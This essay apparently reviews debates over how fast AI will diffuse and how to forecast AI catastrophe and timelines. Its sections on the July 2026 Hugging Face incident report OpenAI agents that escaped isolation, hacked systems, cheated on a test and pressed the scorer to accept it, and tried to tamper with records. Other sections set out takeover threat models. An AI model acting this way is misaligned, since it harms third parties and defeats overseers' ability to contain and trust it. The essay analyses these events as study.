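The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this happened without any decision by a hospital or law firm. A general-purpose chatbot needs little training or installation, so people can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

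Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on which uses are counted. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sides of the debate over how quickly AI is changing work can find a survey that supports them, but neither survey measures how often AI changed what a doctor did.

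The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken so long to develop because present AI learns inefficiently from data, which could improve. Even if AI learned faster, developers would still have to prove that the car was safe. American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its driverless car was no worse. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to drive that far. A fleet of 10,000 would take about seven months, but regulators might not allow so many cars before seeing the evidence. Simulations and records of minor crashes could shorten the wait.

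The *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on fast adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by every firm. AI companies face little regulation and know their own tools well, so most of the usual delays don't apply to them. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It concedes that factories and robots face more barriers, but expects superintelligence to help overcome them, for example by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy.

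That last claim assumes that companies can build superintelligence before the rest of the economy adapts, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They think many obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI itself, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. The argument about diffusion depends partly on whether AI research can speed itself up inside a laboratory. If it can, slow adoption elsewhere would not stop AI companies from building far more capable systems, though it would delay them if those systems need years of experience in ordinary workplaces.

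Newman also argues that a start-up or a lightly regulated country could adopt AI early and outcompete more cautious rivals, much as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws. This is plausible where customers can switch easily. The argument is weaker in medicine or aviation, where a company that breaks the rules may lose its right to operate.

In the debate with Narayanan, Cotra separated two questions that are often merged: when AI will replace the last job, which depends on the slowest adopters, and when it will first have explosive consequences, which depends on the fastest. Narayanan expects the effects outside AI companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them. In a May 2026 follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he and Kapoor acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow adoption by organisations. Their case for gradual economic change therefore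 doesn't show that harm will also be gradual.

### Adoption by people and firms

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said they were using generative AI by May 2026.

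The AI Futures Project would have predicted this, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it too, because they distinguish access and occasional use from diffusion. They cite an August 2024 finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, or about a quarter more output for each hour of AI use. Only 20% of people used personal computers after three years, but the computers cost far more than a chatbot, and the comparison ignores how many hours people used them.

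Narayanan and Kapoor also report that less than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The low figure supports their distinction between access and use, but the sudden rise suggests that not every such gap will take years to close.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (Conversable Economist, December 2025) described adoption as lower than the talk about AI suggested. The share of American firms reporting AI use to the Census Bureau then rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If adoption follows an S-curve with that growth rate, half of firms would be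 using AI a little over three years later.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect steady growth of this kind, but it is only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, whose forecast does not depend on adoption by the typical firm. The measure also counts a bakery the same as a bank, and a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has reorganised around it. A jump from 22% to 60% within a year would be hard to reconcile with the gradual view, whereas several more years of slow growth would fit both views unless AI became much more capable in that time.

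### Revenue

Sales are harder to attribute to curiosity, because customers have to pay. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, had put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, accepted several of their criticisms of adoption charts. The commenter still thought they underestimated AI's spread, partly because AI revenue had grown faster than almost any before it.

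This evidence favours *AI 2027*, which forecast OpenAI's 2025 revenue fairly closely. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no figure to compare, but their account of slow adoption would not have led most readers to expect sales to more than triple in a year. But revenue may come disproportionately from a few heavy users, such as programmers, and it doesn't measure how much customers benefit.

The two companies' combined revenue of about $135 billion, some of it from abroad, equals less than half of one per cent of American economic output. Small industries can grow very fast without changing the economy much. But if that revenue tripled every year, it would pass $3.6 trillion in three years, about a tenth of American output. The gradual view implies that growth will slow well before then, so revenue in 2028 and 2029 should be better evidence of which side is right than revenue so far.

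### More code, but few more products

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work best shows what happens after adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

The formula for a slow step suggests how this could happen. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. This is a rough illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest effect, 180%, and more coding activity does not always mean more useful code.

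Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted a gap between code and finished products. *AI 2027* had also acknowledged that bottlenecks would move as AI took over parts of a job, so the gap does not refute its forecast. The gap is stronger evidence against treating the amount of AI-written code as a measure of economic value. The missing downloads are harder to interpret, because people may not want more software, or the extra releases may have been less useful.

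The same caution applies when a firm's developers submit twice as many pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a product. Both sides would expect good coding tools to have this effect. To tell their views apart, the firm would have to check whether it also delivered products sooner, earned more or needed fewer people. If reviewers could not keep up, the extra requests would just wait in a longer queue.

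Economic statistics have not shown a large break from past trends. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Narayanan and Kapoor summarise in their May 2026 essay, notes that economic growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but also signs that AI is affecting the youngest workers in exposed occupations most. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. However, *AI 2027* placed its sharp acceleration in 2027, so ordinary growth in early 2026 is almost as likely if its forecast is right.

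### Evidence that would change minds

Narayanan has named results that would count against his position. One is AI that learns to handle open-ended tasks by practising on games and simulations, without long experience in real organisations. Another is an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He told Cotra that such an agent would be "super convincing". According to Cotra's August 2026 review, AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

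Narayanan also said his views would change substantially if AI companies were rapidly giving their systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. METR's study of Anthropic suggests the company has moved somewhat in that direction, but AI still depended on people for the most important parts of model training, so this does not meet Narayanan's condition.

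The fast view is harder to test early because its supporters expect most outside effects to come after AI has automated AI research. Slow adoption by ordinary firms before then is therefore only weak evidence against it. Cotra's measure offers a clearer test. The fast view would be wrong if physical technology were still advancing at about its old pace several years after AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

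## How expected abilities become expected dangers

AI may change the economy gradually because organisations take time to adopt it, but attackers don't have to wait for them. A forecast of danger therefore needs its own argument about what would cause the harm, which abilities it would require, and whether people could stop it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers by cause. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to harm others. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power, come from how AI changes society, and can arise even if every system works as intended.

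Grey and Segerie also distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. People usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, but nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe.

### Harms that exist and harms that need new abilities

People already use AI to commit fraud, spread disinformation and break into computers. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes, leaks of personal data and biased hiring. In May 2026 Tobias Adrian and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund warned that AI is amplifying cyber attacks, in an article that DebateUS's *AI Daily* reprinted. They added that extreme losses from such attacks could strain funding, raise doubts about solvency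 and disrupt wider markets. A financial crisis of this kind is still a forecast, and whether it happens depends on how well defences keep up.

AI agents also exceed their authority while doing tasks, for example by leaving their test environment to cheat. This is misalignment on a small scale. METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

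Forecasts of extinction depend on abilities that AI systems have not yet shown, such as making novel weapons. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses. But someone who wanted a weapon would also have to produce it, get it to work and spread it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, found that current AI systems could not take control away from people, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with records of what they had done.

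Present harms can therefore support very different forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI pursue the aims people intend, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The AI researcher Gary Marcus agrees that AI could worsen cyber attacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but he sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports. More fraud next year would not settle their dispute, because fraud is something people do with AI and is little evidence of whether AI could escape their control. Cases of AI agents exceeding their authority are more relevant evidence.

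### The chain behind a loss-of-control forecast

The sceptics in the 2023 study argued that extinction requires many steps. Forecasters can treat a permanent loss of control in the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of five steps:

P(permanent loss of control) = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅

Each probability after the first is the chance of that step if the earlier steps have happened. The table shows the running product for one person who gives every step a 90% chance and another who gives every step 60%.

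| Step | 90% for each step | 60% for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build highly capable systems | 90% | 60% |
| 2. The systems are misaligned | 81% | 36% |
| 3. Nobody corrects this in time | 73% | 22% |
| 4. The systems gain decisive power | 66% | 13% |
| 5. The harm is permanent | 59% | 8% |

Both people consider every step more likely than not, and their disagreement would not look dramatic at any single step. But each step multiplies the ratio between their forecasts by 1.5, so after five steps one forecast is more than seven times the other.

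The chain also needs a deadline, which mostly affects the first step. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. Someone who accepted that 30% but gave superintelligence only a 3% chance of arriving within the year would put the year's risk at about 1%, disagreeing with Christiano only about how soon superintelligence will come.

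One objection to such chains is that people rarely call anything 99% certain, so every extra step lowers the total. If the 90% forecaster splits "the systems are misaligned" into four parts and gives each part 90%, the probability of that step falls to 66%, although nothing about AI has changed. People also tend to forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. If a system is misaligned and nobody has corrected it, its developers were probably careless or the system was good at hiding the problem. Either would make it easier for the system to gain power than it seems today.

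A defender of chains can answer that people make the opposite mistake, overestimating the total, when they don't multiply the probabilities of the steps. A vivid story of an AI takeover can feel likely even when several of its steps are doubtful, and writing the steps down exposes this. Forecasters can also check for bias by estimating the total directly, then with a short chain and a long one, and looking for the reason when the answers differ.

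A second objection is that a chain follows only one route to disaster. Suppose someone gives this route an 8% chance, and also sees a 5% chance that people cause a catastrophe with an AI-designed disease and a 5% chance that humanity gradually hands over all its influence to AI. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, roughly twice the original figure.

The routes are unlikely to be independent, though, because all of them need highly capable systems. If developers never build those, most of the risk disappears. Each extra route also has doubtful steps of its own. There are many routes to safety too, since a new law, a better training method or a failed takeover that alerts everyone could each prevent disaster. Both objections are reasons to distrust any total that comes from one list of steps, but neither shows that a particular total is too low.

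When a forecast multiplies several probabilities together, the final estimate can depend heavily on adjustments made afterwards. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes how its author first assigned probabilities to 11 claims about AI and multiplied them to get a 37.5% chance of doom. If the claims were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 91% to give that result. The author thought the result was far too high and cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and for factors the calculation left out. That adjustment divided the odds by about 17, which is probably more than any single claim did. A year later, the estimate had risen to 17.42%.

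### What happened in the Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets online. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

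OpenAI had set up about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Early accounts described agents looking for the answers to a test. The outside investigators found a more elaborate effort, according to a summary by one of them (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the entire test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating.

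OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

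Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the outside investigators, spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they could not trace how the behaviour had developed since May. The AI they used to help analyse the records repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and was too confident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The main events are well established because OpenAI and the investigators agree on them, but it is less certain why the agents acted as they did.

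### A takeover attempt in miniature

Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, on 9 to 11 November. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the American military. In Christiano's view, the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

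His explanation starts with how developers train models. They reward high scores, so training reinforces whatever raises the score, including cheating. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. On a very hard task, the surest way to get a high score is to control the scoring, as the agents at OpenAI tried to do. People could take that control away, so a more capable system would have a reason to prevent them, even if it didn't hate people or want power for its own sake.

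In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that the incident and similar events have caused "very small-scale harms", but that far more powerful systems behaving the same way might cause irreversible ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. She and Christiano are married, as Mother Jones reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

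The step from a small incident to an irreversible one is the most contested part of this account. thezvi, who largely shares Christiano's concern, suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could snowball, and lists several ways it might not. An AI system might get its high score and have no further use for control. It might hold back because of the consequences or the risk of failure. People might notice while they could still undo the damage. Each of these would break the chain at the third or fourth step.

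### An ordinary failure of security

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, considers the public account of the incident close to science fiction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (Mounk), he calls the incident "a total failure of the test environment" and blames incompetence and negligence. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety controls, which he thinks was reasonable in a test, but then failed to contain the models. He compares this to cutting a car's brake line and finding that the car crashes. He also objects to talk of a thousand conspirators, because the agents were all copies of one program running in parallel.

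In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) makes a related argument, criticising Patel for writing of agent "civilizations", a "conspiracy" and agents that "sacrificed" themselves. Olson argues that such words suggest feelings for which there is no evidence and draw attention away from the people at OpenAI who saw warning signs and failed to act. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee had likewise said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

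Kaplan and Olson are right that people could have prevented the incident. OpenAI found that warnings had been missed, and it says its ordinary safeguards would have caught the behaviour, though nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim about safeguards. Olson's objection applies more to Patel's wording than to Christiano's argument, which depends only on behaviour that reliably raises scores, whether or not the system has feelings.

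Kaplan is less convincing when he denies that the agents broke out at all. Weak controls don't explain why the agents bypassed them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models exploited flaws to do so. The fact that the agents were copies of one program is also less reassuring than he suggests, because a bad tendency in one copy is probably in all of them, which could make joint misbehaviour easier. However, the copies did not behave identically, since about 500 of the 1,200 stayed out of the attack.

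The two readings largely agree about the July 2026 incident. Poor containment made it possible, and training had produced agents that would exploit such weaknesses. The readings differ about what happens as models improve. Kaplan's implies that such incidents should become rare once companies secure their tests properly, whereas Christiano's implies that better models will find flaws their developers missed and hide their actions more successfully. METR's dozens of other cases are mild evidence against blaming OpenAI's negligence alone, but hurried companies may all make the same mistakes.

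The chain helps show how far the incident should move a forecast. The incident is evidence about the second and third steps, misalignment and late correction. If the person who gave every step 60% raised both of these to 90%, their total would rise from 8% to about 17%. That is a large increase, but the total is still far below 59%, because the incident is weak evidence about whether AI systems could gain decisive power or keep it. People regained control in this case, and the agents' opponents were an unprepared testing team and one company, not a government that knew it was under attack.

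### What opponents disagree about

Kaplan and Christiano agree on many facts but disagree about causes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, suggests that this is typical. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used three language models to analyse almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often with AI researchers and executives.

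Two of the models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises. The third compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions. About three-quarters of the conclusions also needed premises that the speaker had left unstated, and the models filled these in.

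Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs, most of them between people who had never debated each other. In 82% of pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For each contradiction, the researchers used the models to look for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares each type's share of the root disagreements with the share expected from how often that type of premise occurs in the arguments. The root disagreements not shown in the table concerned definitions.

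| What the root disagreement is about | Existential risk: found (expected) | Jobs: found (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| What will happen | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Much of what the guests said was factual, but facts accounted for a much smaller share of their disagreements. Values mattered least of the four categories. Value judgements seemed to play a larger part than expected only in arguments about AI companions, where the sample was too small to be sure.

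The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others held that because AI is designed rather than evolved, it would lack the drives that might lead it to do harm. Koçak and colleagues therefore see the main dispute as whether AI is an artefact that its makers can anticipate or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee. Kaplan's car fits the first description well, and Christiano's agents fit the second.

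Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments against the summaries and found nothing invented. Neither had reservations about 196 of them. The check did not cover the later step, in which the models judged where two people disagreed. A model that supplies unstated premises may also make speakers sound more consistent than they are. The shares give every disagreement equal weight, though a single dispute about values could matter more to someone than several about causes.

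The main result is still credible, because the 2023 collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters reached a similar conclusion with a completely different method. The result also fits the chain, in which every step is a forecast or a claim about causes. The podcasts end before the Hugging Face incident, so the study cannot show whether the incident has made the argument more about facts.

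### Which steps the main positions dispute

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disputes several steps in this argument. In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually, which leaves time to correct mistakes. He expected AI assistants to protect people from manipulation by other AI systems, much as filters block spam. He also expected new methods to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single system gains a lasting advantage. He added that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures.

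The study contrasts him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single error and keep it that way for a century or more. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual and whether people could recover from a failure.

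LeCun's argument is strong for fraud, spam and most hacking, where defenders can lose many times and still improve. It is weaker for a failure that defenders cannot recover from, because people developed past countermeasures after attacks they had survived. Good AI also does not automatically help the defender. According to Kaplan, when Hugging Face tried to use OpenAI's software to investigate the attack, the software refused to discuss it, though OpenAI could change that rule. Yampolskiy's argument has a different weakness. Nobody can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash either, and a forecaster cannot tell from the lack of a guarantee whether the risk is 1% or 99%.

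Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the later steps of the chain very likely. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he says that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely result is that everyone dies. Developers "grow" modern AI by adjusting trillions of numbers automatically, so they can't fix a misbehaving model by finding and correcting a faulty line of code. This is a good reason to expect some misalignment, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will correct it, since developers can retrain a model without understanding every part of it. Christiano's examples of cleverer cheating raise the question of how reliably retraining works.

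Christiano is less certain than Soares about the outcome but expects the first step very soon. In his second lecture, he cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems now did around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning could see a similar jump because it resembles mathematics. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. This difference is important because confirming a mathematical proof doesn't require a large experiment.

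His warnings carry some weight because they depart from his earlier views. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But he says any figure is a subjective opinion, because he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, lower than his November figure for the coming year. Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the lectures, has given odds of 10% to 20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Even in the small community that worries most about these risks, the usual view is that they are a few years away, according to Mother Jones.

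Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt the fourth step. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and is glad that people study them. But he argues in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the bottlenecks slowing AI's benefits will also slow its harms.

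This argument is persuasive where an AI system needs people to give it authority. A bank will not hand over its accounts to a system it does not trust, and until organisations hand over such control, there is less for a misaligned system to control. The argument is less persuasive where a system takes access that nobody gave it. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents, so caution about adopting AI would not have kept them out. In such cases, the important bottlenecks are security and monitoring at the companies that build the most capable models, and OpenAI found its own to be inadequate.

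## How forecasters change their minds

Several well-known forecasters changed their predicted dates for advanced AI within two weeks of METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Such a change can be a sensible response to news or a sign that the earlier forecast was careless. A rule from probability theory partly distinguishes the two.

### Revisions that a forecaster can foresee

As the case of the 2023 sceptics illustrated, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next piece of evidence, each weighted by how likely it is. Take a forecaster who, in October 2026, gave a 40% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. She knew that METR was about to report, and thought there was a 25% chance it would find that progress had doubled in speed. That finding would raise her estimate to 70%, and any other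 finding would lower it to 30%:

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

Her forecast is consistent, even though she has a three in four chance of lowering it, because the unlikely rise is larger than the likely fall. But if she read Anthropic's own estimates and decided that METR was as likely to find a doubling as not, the average of her two possible later forecasts would become 50%, and she should move to 50% without waiting for METR. A forecaster who can tell which way their probability will move on average should move it now.

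The rule applies to probabilities, but forecasters usually publish median dates, which can drift predictably. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, the median arrival date is always about 6.6 years away. Each year without AGI therefore moves the date a year later, and the forecaster can predict this move with 90% confidence. This drift is not a mistake, because in the other 10% of cases AGI arrives that year.

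More data doesn't always make a forecaster more certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether the evidence from 2026 should narrow its range of dates for fully automated coding. The project answered that it should on average, but that slow progress could widen the range.

### Two years of moving dates

The table shows Kokotajlo's published forecasts. The last row gives the shared view of everyone who wrote the November update. An Automated Coder could replace a company's software engineers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could also replace its researchers.

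| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2028 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. In those rows, the forecast moved two years later during 2025, then more than a year earlier between December and April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount in those months.

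*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's revised model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before then. METR's November report also questioned assumptions about the size of this speedup.

Press coverage made the delay look larger than it was. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. But the scenario's 2027 date was already earlier than its authors' median forecasts. The article also quotes AI risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said many people had pushed back their dates over the previous year after seeing how uneven AI's performance was. On Metaculus, the median date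 for "weakly general" AI also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had three ways to date the automated coder, based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It preferred uplift, because it is easier to say what uplift an automated coder would imply than what time horizon. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

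waiting time = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which put the date about 21 months away, in May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in April, which Kokotajlo discounted because people tend to overestimate such gains. Using 4 instead would bring the date forward to September 2027. Using 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, would delay it to about May 2030.

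All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Less than three months later, they changed their forecast substantially.

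### Reactions to the November report

Lifland and colleagues took METR's central estimates at face value and calculated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran many simulations with their model and kept those in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median simulation reached the milestone in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates were later, because the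 speed-up in those simulations had grown more slowly than it typically did in simulations that reached 1.7 in November.

The February date relies on simulations that the group had considered very unlikely in August, and on treating METR's rough estimate as exact. A forecaster might think METR had a 60% chance of publishing such an estimate if the true speed-up was 1.7 or more, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. If they had started by giving a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, they should then raise that to 20%, which still leaves a smaller speed-up more likely. The 60% and 10% are only illustrative, and a forecaster who allowed for errors in the model would have started above 4%. Lifland and colleagues made their conclusion conditional on METR being right, and their overall forecasts were less extreme than the February date, with a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar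 work would arrive before 2028.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote that he now thought it much more likely that AI research would be automated soon, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models.

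He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the second and third slightly stronger. A shortage of computing power for experiments would affect the second link. METR's finding is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It does not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

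Under Davidson's division, people who accept that progress became faster but doubt that AI caused it also have to explain the speed-up some other way. If hiring and computing power for experiments did not grow much faster either, they have to conclude that a given amount of research now produces more progress than they thought, which would strengthen the third link. Davidson still thinks the evidence could go either way, and is less confident of an explosion than Lifland and his colleagues seem to be.

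AI's progress in mathematics is a large reason Patel changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In 2024, models could barely solve school competition problems. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced that one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel expects a similar jump in AI research, because companies can measure whether a new method trains a better model.

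The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need working methods more than new theory. This answers Ord well, but Patel's comparison with mathematics has the same weakness as Christiano's, since AI research, unlike mathematics, needs expensive experiments. Patel's change of mind is also not independent of the AI Futures Project's, because Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay.

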